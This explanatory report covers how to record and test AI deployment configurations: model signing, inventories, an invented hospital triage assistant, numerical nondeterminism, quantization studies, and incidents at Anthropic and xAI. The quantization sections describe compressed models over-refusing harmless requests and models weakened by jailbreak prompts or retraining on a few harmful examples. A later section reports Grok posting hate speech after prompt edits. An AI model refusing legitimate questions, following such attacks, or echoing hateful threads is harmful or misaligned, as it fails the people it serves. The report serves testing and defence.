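Two kinds of tool can fill in parts of the record automatically, and vendors sometimes present them as more complete than they are.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for *model signing* from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the model's folder, such as weights, settings and tokenizer, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hashes and check the signature. The check fails if any file has been altered. NVIDIA says it signs all the models it hosts in its own catalogue this way.

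A publisher must also protect its signing keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a method in which the training system obtains a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model and is tied to the identity of the developer or system that requested it. The signature goes into a log that others can inspect, so an insider who signed a rogue model in the company's name would leave a trace.

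A successful signature check shows who signed the files and that they match the ones signed. It does not show that the model is accurate or safe, or what the server does with the files. Some runtimes can round the weights to 4 bits as they load them, so the files on disk pass the check even though the model in memory is different. A signature on Llama 4 Maverick would have proved that a download came from Meta, but it would have exposed the leaderboard substitution only if someone had compared the download's manifest with that of the version Meta submitted. The third-party 4-bit copies that Kaya describes have new files, which the original signature does not match, so their users must trust whoever did the rounding.

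Maruseac and colleagues mentioned plans to add the model version and the hardware used to the signed data. Sharif, in an individual draft with no official standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes signing quantized weights separately and using keys tied to a particular running copy of a model. These keys are meant to address the gap between the model stored on disk and the one running on the server.

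*Inventories* cover more of the configuration, but with less certainty. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers the general kind. The G7 list adds elements for AI, including model hashes, tokenizers, databases, runtime environments, firmware, filters and a link to a hardware list. It has no element for the system prompt, decoding settings or precision, so it shares some of the gaps in the regulatory texts. The working group warns that an inventory alone is not sufficient and has to feed other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

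The two main file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have fields for this information, but a valid file may contain very little of it. SPDX's *AI*, the page that defines the format's AI profile in version 3.0.1, sets two conditions for conformance. Both concern licences, so a file can conform without mentioning the runtime or the prompt. Temperature does not belong in SPDX's *hyperparameter* field, which covers settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* reserves official names for properties of models, tokenizers and prompts, so different companies can use the same label for the same thing.

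The next version of SPDX should come closer to a full configuration record. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists new profiles for hardware, services and safety, and describes a format that links components to one another instead of listing them flat. An operator could then record, for example, that a container depends on a particular firmware version. Bennet, who co-chairs the group responsible for the AI profile, says in her talk abstract that the profile gains entries for agents, prompts and retrieval. However, SPDX (2026) released this version in January as a candidate for testing and warned that features might change or disappear, and SPDX's *News & Announcements* page showed no final release by late September. For now, an operator can use either format for the parts it handles well and keep prompts, decoding settings and permissions in an ordinary versioned document that refers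 to the inventory by its hash.

### A hospital's record, filled in

The hospital, assistant and values in this example are all invented. Patients of nine clinics send messages through a website. An assistant built on an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters reads each message and suggests to a nurse whether it is routine, needs a same-day reply or is an emergency. The nurse sees the suggestion beside the message and decides.

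| Element | Recorded value | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 30 files, SHA-256 hash of each; no adapter | Fixed |
| Precision | 16-bit, including stored intermediate results; no quantization | Fixed |
| Runtime | Hash of the container image; named attention kernel; prefix caching on; speculative decoding off | Fixed |
| Simultaneous requests | 1 to 16 | Ranged |
| Accelerator | Four GPUs of one type, 80 GB each, in one server | Fixed |
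| GPU driver | Two versions, both tested | Ranged |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Hash of each; no override in the runtime | Fixed |
| Decoding | Temperature 0; at most 300 tokens; answer must begin with one of the three labels | Fixed |
| System prompt | Version 12, full text and hash | Fixed |
| Clinic details inserted in the prompt | Names and opening hours of the nine clinics | Ranged |
| Triage protocols | Snapshot of 1 September 2026, 212 documents; log of later changes | Monitored |
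| Search | Hash of the embedding model; 400-token passages with a 50-token overlap; best five passages | Fixed |
| Tools | Read-only access to age, medication list and last ten messages | Fixed |
| Filters | List of phrases that mark a message as an emergency before the model runs; "no suggestion" if the answer has no valid label | Fixed |
| Fallback | No second model; after ten seconds the nurse sees the message without a suggestion | Fixed |
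| Nurse's screen | Version number; shows the label and the full explanation | Fixed |

The protocols are the only monitored element because clinical advice has to stay current. The full entry for that row includes details omitted from the table. Only the hospital's triage committee may publish a protocol, and the software stores the versions of the five passages with every suggestion. The committee receives an alert if the weekly share of emergency suggestions falls outside its usual range of 3% to 8%. A flu outbreak could trigger the same alert, so an alert starts an inquiry but does not by itself prove that a document caused a fault.

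Some of the fixed rows record decisions that people might not think of as configuration. For example, the hospital chose to show no suggestion when the model's answer has no valid label. Filling in "routine" would have given every case a label, but it could have hidden a heart attack among the routine cases. Any programmer who wants to change this behavior must now go through the change process.

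The tools row is short, but changing it could matter more than changing the runtime. Suppose the hospital later gave the assistant permission to reorder the nurses' queue. Its suggestions would stay the same, but a mislabeled message about chest pain would drop to the bottom before a nurse had read it. The risk grid in the FDA's discussion paper, as Innolitics summarizes it, scores both how independently a function acts and the consequence of a wrong output. The paper places advice on whether to seek emergency care for chest pain high on the grid even when the software only informs.

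The entries also depend on one another. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 GB, too much for any one of the hospital's 80 GB GPUs. At 4 bits they would take up about 35 GB and fit on one GPU, freeing the other three. A hospital with a tight budget has good reason to make that change, which would alter the precision row, the accelerator row and the hashes in the weights row together, and probably the kernel as well.

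## Changes to precision, runtime and accelerator

If the hospital rounds its assistant's weights to 4 bits and moves it to a single GPU, the model keeps its name, system prompt and documents, but nearly every number in the computation changes slightly. Rounding may scatter the replies, making some better and others worse while their average quality stays the same. It may also shift them, so that the system makes one kind of mistake more often. Testers have to tell the two apart because scatter is hard to avoid, while a shift can invalidate the original test results.

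### How a busy server changes an answer

A computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each addition. Suppose it kept three digits and had to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. The second 4 disappears in the same way, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then rounds the exact total of 1,008 to 1,010.

Language models commonly run in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, compared with about seven for a 32-bit floating-point number.

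The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. Runtimes process several users' requests together in a *batch* to keep the chip's many cores occupied. In a large batch, each core can add up all of one request's numbers. With a single request, most cores would sit idle, so the software splits the sum among several of them and combines the subtotals. In the example, one core might take the 1,000 and another the two 4s, which would change the total from 1,000 to 1,010. No information passes between users, but a pharmacist's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

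This account comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an older explanation for the variation, which is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the sum depends on that order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and objects that the routines that generate text almost never add numbers in the order they arrive. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time.

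The disagreement matters for testing. If batch size is the main cause, the variation would appear only under real traffic. An engineer who sends one prompt a hundred times to an idle test server may then get identical replies and wrongly conclude that the system always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how much replies vary at temperature zero by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. Each reply ran to 1,000 tokens. The lab got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. The experiment shows that wording varied on this one prompt, but it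 does not show whether quality varies.

The lab then substituted routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. These routines were slower. With a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Even with them, a different GPU or library version may round differently, so after a change of chip, the old and new servers could each give consistent replies that differ from the other's.

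A difference in the last digit changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setup, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding picked a different word in each setup, and the rest of the reply depended on that word.

Long replies contain more near-ties, so rounding is more likely to change them. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a 300-token reply would have a 97% chance of staying the same, while a 30,000-token reply would have about a 5% chance. Reasoning models are especially likely to be affected because they write long working text before they answer.

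### Accuracy on different hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested whether this scatter affects scores as well as wording. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, with greedy decoding in 12 setups. The setups varied the type of NVIDIA GPU (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points, on two mathematics benchmarks.

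| Model | AIME'24 (30 problems), bf16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, bf16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation", which understates the spread. For 12 results to have a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the best and worst must differ by more than 17 points, or at least six of the 30 problems. This is not evidence that one of the chips is worse, because deciding every problem in every setup by coin toss would have given a standard deviation of about 9.1 points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 30). Changing the hardware seems to have had much the same effect as drawing a new set of answers,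 and that effect is larger on a test with only 30 problems. On the larger MATH500, the same model varied by about one point.

Sampling experiments support this reading. With 16 answers per AIME problem at a temperature of 0.7, the Qwen-based reasoning model's average accuracy varied by 1.7 points across six setups, and with 64 answers it varied by 0.4 points. Averaging more answers reduces random scatter but would not remove a real difference between chips.

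Token probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and more with small batches than with large ones. They also varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. Computing everything in 32 bits nearly eliminated the differences but doubled memory use and running time compared with bf16. One proposed compromise stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before use, which needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation.

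The same caution applies to software updates that sound routine. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper on variability in language models, lists driver versions and library updates among the causes of small numerical differences. It also cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. The hospital's record allows two driver versions, so its staff should have tested both but should not expect identical text under both.

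### Caches and draft models

Prefix caching doesn't change the mathematics, but it can change the order in which numbers are added. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a routine processes 128 tokens in blocks of 32, which takes four blocks. If 80 of the tokens are already cached and the routine handles them separately, it needs three blocks for those and two for the remaining 48, so the order of addition changes. The first request after a server restarts, when the cache is empty, can therefore get a different answer from the same request an hour later. Some runtimes also process long inputs in pieces, which has the same effect.

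Speculative decoding needs more care because it can cause either scatter or a shift, depending on the rule for accepting the draft model's tokens. Under the standard rule, the runtime accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for the token and q is the draft model's. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

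Suppose the large model assigns "avoid" a probability of 60% and "take" 40%, while the draft model assigns them 80% and 20%. The draft model proposes "avoid" 80% of the time, and the runtime accepts three quarters of those proposals, which is 60% of the total. It replaces the rejected ones, 20% of the total, with "take", and accepts every proposal of "take", another 20%. The output is therefore "avoid" 60% of the time and "take" 40% of the time, the same as if the large model had run alone. At temperature zero, the runtime accepts a proposal only if it is the large model's most likely token.

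With this rule, replacing the draft model affects speed but not the probabilities. Some variation remains because the large model checks several tokens in one pass and so may group its sums differently. If the runtime instead accepted any token to which the large model gave a probability of at least 30%, it would accept every proposal in this example, and the answers would follow the draft model's 80% and 20%. Loosening the rule for extra speed therefore partly replaces the model, so the operator should test it as a model change.

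### What 4-bit rounding did to three small models

Unlike the effects above, quantization introduces a permanent error. A common method divides the weights into groups of 64 and allows each group 16 evenly spaced values. If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, the permitted values are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. Batch size varies from one request to the next, but this 0.02 error is present in every request, so it could push the model's behaviour consistently in one direction.

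Kaya tested whether it does by measuring refusals of harmful requests in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Kaya sent each prompt to both the original bf16 model and a compressed copy, then compared the two replies. Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry.

The study used two settings. In the *forced start*, the software wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued the reply. This measures how easily the model abandons a refusal. In the *free start*, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, and generated the whole reply. A larger language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

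Before testing 4-bit copies, Kaya measured how much the results changed after rounding to 8 bits, which should hardly matter. The 8-bit copies assigned almost the same probabilities to reference text as the originals. In the forced start, however, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three models' replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's verdict changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts. The overall rate of harmful replies didn't change significantly in any model. Running the original twice gave identical text, so the runtime didn't cause these differences. Changed verdicts on a tenth of the prompts are therefore not a sign of damage, and a tester who counted them as failures would reject a harmless update.

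Two of the models shifted at 4 bits. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of prompts that got a compliant reply.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant in the main tests. The rise was in compressed Qwen2.5-3B, which continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0%. The compressed and original versions differed on 101 prompts, and the compressed one did worse on 68 of them. The fall was in Llama-3.2-3B, which complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. The 8-bit copy showed no such fall.

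The compressed Llama model had not become better at recognizing harm, even though its result looks like an improvement. It also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak 5.7 points more often, in a comparison that Kaya describes as exploratory. In the hospital, an assistant with this problem might decline to discuss an overdose with the pharmacist trying to treat it.

The usual checks predicted neither shift. The 4-bit format MXFP4 reduced accuracy on reference text the most in all three models but did not change Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour. Llama-3.2-3B lost the least accuracy on reference text at 4 bits but shifted the most. Bits per weight was no better a predictor. A build of Qwen2.5-3B with 5.00 bits per weight shifted by 4.1 points, while Q4_K_M, a popular recipe from the llama.cpp runtime with the same 5.00 bits, shifted neither of the two models.

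Kaya then asked whether the particular rounding error mattered or whether any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. The rounding error for each weight is the compressed value minus the original. Kaya built artificial models with weights disturbed by the same amount in other patterns, shuffling the errors within each group of 64 in some, replacing them with random noise in others, and reversing the sign of every error in a mirror version. Further versions used half or twice the real error.

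The six shuffled and random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, both close to zero. The mirror versions moved in the opposite direction from the real ones, by −3.0 points for Qwen and +3.7 for Llama, though neither result was significant alone. Behaviour also changed almost in proportion to the size of the real error. At half the error, Llama was already 5.8 points less compliant, but its accuracy on reference text was nearly the same as the original's, so a developer who checked only general quality would have missed the change in compliance.

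The evidence that the specific error determines the direction of the shift is good for Qwen2.5-3B and somewhat weaker for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled versions moved by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, on average nearly half of the real shift, and one random version moved by +6.5. Six draws are too few to describe what a typical disturbance does. Either way, an operator can't rely on results for somebody else's 4-bit file, because a new file is a new draw.

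Kaya also tested whether changes in behaviour could be detected inside the models, by measuring how far each compressed copy shifted the internal activity associated with refusal. The real errors shifted it in the expected direction, but so did several versions whose behaviour stayed the same, so checking how a build behaves still requires running it and reading its replies.

The study has limits that make its numbers less reliable. Kaya stopped each reply at 128 tokens, and the automatic judge often missed harm in replies that were cut off. Human labels, all made by Kaya, gave a much larger shift for Qwen2.5-3B, 19.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33. All the experiments ran on one Apple computer with 16 GB of memory in about 108 hours, which suggests that many operators could run a similar comparison for a small model.

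### Why other studies disagree

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger safety losses. It tested four compression methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful instructions that a model follows. The original Llama followed 0.3%. With three of the methods, using harmless data to assist the compression, the 4-bit copies followed between 16.9% and 42.3%. General quality scores barely changed.

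Besides rounding the model's weights, these three methods retrain it on a small dataset to recover lost quality. Earlier research has shown that retraining even on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. The 8-bit copies followed 15.1% to 41.7% of harmful instructions, almost as many as the 4-bit copies, which suggests that retraining caused most of the weakening. When Chen and colleagues put ten harmful examples into the retraining data, the 4-bit copies of Llama followed more than 70% of harmful instructions. An operator who downloads a compressed model from a stranger may be unable to find out what data was used to compress it.

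The fourth method, AWQ, doesn't retrain the model, so it is closer to what Kaya tested. With unusually random sampling, Llama's attack success rate rose from 29.8% to 42.4% at 4 bits and 39.1% at 8 bits. The 8-bit result conflicts with Kaya, which found 8-bit copies harmless. The two studies used different models, compression methods and sampling, so it isn't possible to say which difference explains the conflict.

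Compression can also reduce safety more in some languages than in others. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, compared five methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One test presented harmful instructions in English, Korean and Arabic and counted safe replies. After compression with GPTQ, a common 4-bit method, Qwen-2.5-7B's rate of safe replies fell by 0.1 points in English, 6.8 in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell by 4.6 points in English and 16.5 in Arabic. A clinic that tested its compressed assistant only in English could miss a larger loss of safety for Arabic-speaking patients.

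The same study shows that a test can overstate or understate a change in safety. GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions from 76.5% to 34.7%, but its attack success rate on a set of forbidden instructions rose by only 0.6 points. Another method left Gemma-7B producing nonsense, which automatic classifiers scored as a 100% attack success rate on two benchmarks. The study excluded that case, but anyone reading a few of the replies would have spotted the problem.

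The abstract's claim that compression "consistently degrades" the models overstates the fairness results. Most changes were small, and many measures improved, especially for Qwen-2.5-7B.

As a remedy, Al Hakim and colleagues also propose finding the weights that matter most for safety and fairness and keeping them at 16 bits. Their main setting kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, for an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. At that average, the hospital's 70-billion-parameter model would take up 98 GB, too much for the single 80 GB GPU that made compression attractive. The remedy also raised Llama's share of safe replies in Korean from 15% in the original model to 66%. That is an improvement, but a copy so different from the original needs its own tests, including one for refusals of legitimate questions.

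Audits that Kaya cites also conflict with one another. Kadadekar (2026) found changes in refusal of up to 57 points for some AWQ, GPTQ and very low-bit builds, but no more than three points for any Q4_K_M build. Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) compared 66 compressed variants and found that no method was consistently safest. Prasad and Pal (2026) found that some models refuse more after compression. If each file has its own rounding error, as Kaya argues, these results can all be correct for the files each team tested.

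### Larger models

Kaya, Chen and colleagues, and Al Hakim and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters. The hospital's model is about nine times that size, and many commercial systems are probably even larger.

Larger models may change less when compressed. Al Hakim and colleagues report that Kharinaev and colleagues found larger models more consistent across compression methods, and Hong and colleagues (2024) found negligible losses of fairness in 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. One possible explanation is that larger models start with a wider gap between their first choice and the alternative. Wu and colleagues (2026) concluded from a study of 16 models that compression narrows this gap, so a wider one leaves more room before a decision flips. It is unclear whether larger models do have wider gaps where it matters, such as on borderline medical questions.

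The evidence on batch effects is firmer, because Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different replies from a model with 235 billion parameters. Large models also tend to run on more chips, and Yuan and colleagues found more variation with four GPUs than with two. They did not test models above 70 billion parameters and warn that those may behave differently. An operator who compresses a large model has no good evidence on whether it will shift by ten points.

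### Three faults at Anthropic

Rounding explains small differences between correctly working installations, but software faults can do more harm. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that reduced the quality of the company's Claude models in August and September 2025 without any change to the weights. The company runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

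The first fault, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for an upcoming version that could accept inputs of a million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change misrouted many more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one request misrouted. Some were affected much more severely, because the router tended to send a user's later requests to the same server as the earlier ones.

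On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A speed optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The company reversed the change on 2 September.

The history of the remaining fault began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. Part of the software worked in 16 bits and part in 32, so the two parts could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they deployed a fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer necessary.

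The workaround had been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. The company went back to the earlier code, then switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

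Anthropic gives the share of traffic only for the routing fault, so outsiders can't judge how much traffic the other two affected. The company also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders can't check that from the post.

The faults got past benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups of users. Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its final answer to a test question could still be right. The evaluations were noisy, the symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the change in traffic routing, which had looked like ordinary maintenance.

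Average accuracy can hide a fault that affects only a small share of requests. If misrouted requests were 20 points less accurate than the rest and made up 0.8% of traffic, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points. That is much smaller than the standard error of about 1.3 points on a 1,000-question benchmark with accuracy around 80%. In the worst hour the fall would have been 3.2 points, but only a test that passed through the same router as users' requests could have shown it.

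Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working installation from a broken one, and has said it will run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release. Complaints from a very large number of users helped it find the faults, but the hospital has only nine clinics, and a nurse who sees one strange explanation in a month will probably ignore it. Counting the explanations that contain characters from the wrong alphabet takes almost no effort, and would have caught the second of these faults within days.

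## Changes to decoding settings, system prompt, retrieval and tool policy

Compressing a model is a planned project, but changing its system prompt can take a minute in a web console. If a ward manager added a sentence to the triage assistant's instructions, the weights, runtime and chip would still match the hospital's record. Operators edit prompts, decoding settings, document stores and permissions more often than weights, and usually with less review. Some of these edits change answers more than rounding does. They can be easier to test, though, because the fault often shows up in a recognizable kind of request, such as one that needs a long answer or a tool.

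### Length limits, reasoning effort and temperature

A length limit can cut a reply off before it reaches the answer. To measure the effect on scores, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and changed only the limit.

| Limit (tokens) | Replies that hit the limit | Correct answers |
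|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A tester who saw only the score at 256 tokens would think the model could solve half the problems, when most of its replies had stopped early. After any change to the token limit, the model or the prompt, the tester should count the replies that hit the limit. Verma recommends raising the limit on a separate sample until almost no replies reach it and the score stops rising.

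A token limit that suits one mode can be far too short for another. With Qwen3-8B's reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, accuracy was 8.4%, because the reasoning used all 256 tokens before the model could answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar loss in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Cutting its limit from about 8,000 tokens to about 2,000 lowered its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its replies hit the limit.

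The triage assistant is fairly well protected because its answers must begin with the label. If the limit cuts an answer short, the nurse loses only the end of the explanation. If an edit put the explanation first, perhaps to make the model go through the symptoms before choosing, the limit could cut off the label instead.

Lower reasoning effort is harder to notice because every reply still finishes. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic changed the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium because long stretches of reasoning made the program appear frozen for some users. Anthropic's April post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, says that internal tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most users stayed on the default, and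 the company reversed the change on 7 April.

The tests found the loss in this case, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. Reporting results separately for hard tasks, which need the longest reasoning, might have helped. A trial with a small group of users could have shown their reaction before the new default reached everyone.

Raising the triage assistant's temperature from its current setting of zero would let less likely labels through. Suppose the model assigns "emergency" a probability of 90% and "routine" 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.7, the probabilities are about 96% and 4%. If the hospital raised the temperature to 0.7 to make the explanations less repetitive, about one in 24 identical messages about chest pain would be labeled "routine". Ten test runs of that message would miss the error about two times in three, and a tester would need about 70 runs for a 95%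 chance of seeing it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, varied the temperature and random seed and got different verdicts on 18% to 28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, so safety results from one setting have failed to hold at others.

Settings left at the runtime's defaults matter too. Verma cites work by Pape and colleagues (2026) in which one reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five runtimes, partly because their defaults differed. Comparing the recorded settings before and after an upgrade would reveal a changed default.

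### What xAI reported about Grok

A line in the system prompt precedes every conversation, so it can change replies on unrelated subjects. Reading the line is a poor way to predict its effect. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still only predicting the next word.

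In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on the social network X, even when users had asked about unrelated topics such as enterprise software. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, which bypassed the company's review of prompt changes and directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from editing them without review, and to have staff monitor the replies around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) describes a similar explanation from February, when an xAI co-founder said an employee's unapproved edit had made Grok censor sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump.

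At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated software upstream of its Grok bot, and the update added outdated instructions to the text that the model received. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler until xAI disabled it 16 hours later. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI then experimented with removing parts of the instructions to find which ones had caused the posts. It blamed three lines, which described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", asked it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and asked it to reply engagingly, like a human. xAI said these lines led the bot to echo whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech, and that the underlying language model was not the cause.

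xAI did have a testing process. The fullest copy of its statement, on a web page titled *groks instructies*, describes tests of each new language model alone, followed by tests of the model connected to the bot's prompt and tools. The company does not explain how the July update got through. After the fix, it simulated the threads that had provoked the replies. The same simulation would have been a good test beforehand, with a fixed collection of hostile threads that engineers replay after every change to the prompt or to the code that assembles it. For the May edit, a handful of dull questions about unrelated subjects would have been enough.

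Logging the complete text that the model receives in production and comparing it with the approved version would have caught the July instructions without generating any replies. Checking only the approved prompt file would have missed them, because the extra lines came from elsewhere. Willison noticed that one of the blamed lines did not appear in the history of prompts that xAI had published, and suggested that the company publish its prompts automatically at every deployment. Until then, an outsider who rebuilt Grok from the public prompts could have been testing a different configuration from the deployed one.

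All of this comes from xAI's own accounts, and the company had an interest in blaming a stray edit rather than its model. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI gave no names and little technical detail for the May incident. Grok's posts about a "rogue employee" don't count as evidence, since a chatbot has no special information about how its operator came to change its prompt.

### A reviewed prompt edit that still did harm

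According to the Claude Code post-mortem, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing found no regression, and Anthropic released the instruction with the model on 16 April 2026.

While investigating users' complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (*ablation*) and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. It had written the instruction to address a habit of Opus 4.7, but two older models given the same prompt also got worse.

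Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and limits model-specific instructions to the intended model. It also gradually rolls out changes that might reduce quality. Customers who used the same models directly through the API never received the faulty instruction, so a benchmark run through the API would not have detected the problem.

Testers also have to check the software that extracts the answer from the model's reply. Verma scored one fixed set of GSM8K replies using three different rules for finding the final number, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. A prompt edit that changes only the format of the answer can therefore look like a large loss of ability.

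### The chat template

The chat template assembles the model's input, so an error there can make a carefully tested prompt perform badly. Studies disagree on whether using a template improves accuracy. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), which used questions that often required combining several facts, Qwen3-8B answered 65.2% correctly with its template and 59.2% without it, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 61.5% and 56.0%. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that templates lowered accuracy on all six models in its experiments, and therefore left them out. Qwen3-8B was in both studies, so the effect seems to depend on the task and the scoring as well as on the model. Chat products normally apply the template, so a score obtained without it may not reflect the product's performance.

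Tool calls are especially sensitive because the model must write them in an exact format that a program can read. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) tested tool calling with vLLM, a widely used runtime. For Mistral models, the officially recommended template for making several calls at once raised the error rate from 2% to 42%. An operator would probably notice that, but other mismatches are harder to spot because the server reports success and returns an empty list of tool calls, as it would if the model had decided not to use a tool. In the hospital, the triage assistant might then judge a message without having fetched the patient's medication list.

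Adding a system prompt can break tool calls. The template of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model, inserts a default prompt if the operator hasn't supplied one. According to *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026), tool calls were reliable only with the exact text the template produces in this default case, including the whitespace before the list of tools. This is probably because the model was never trained on the text produced when an operator supplies a prompt.

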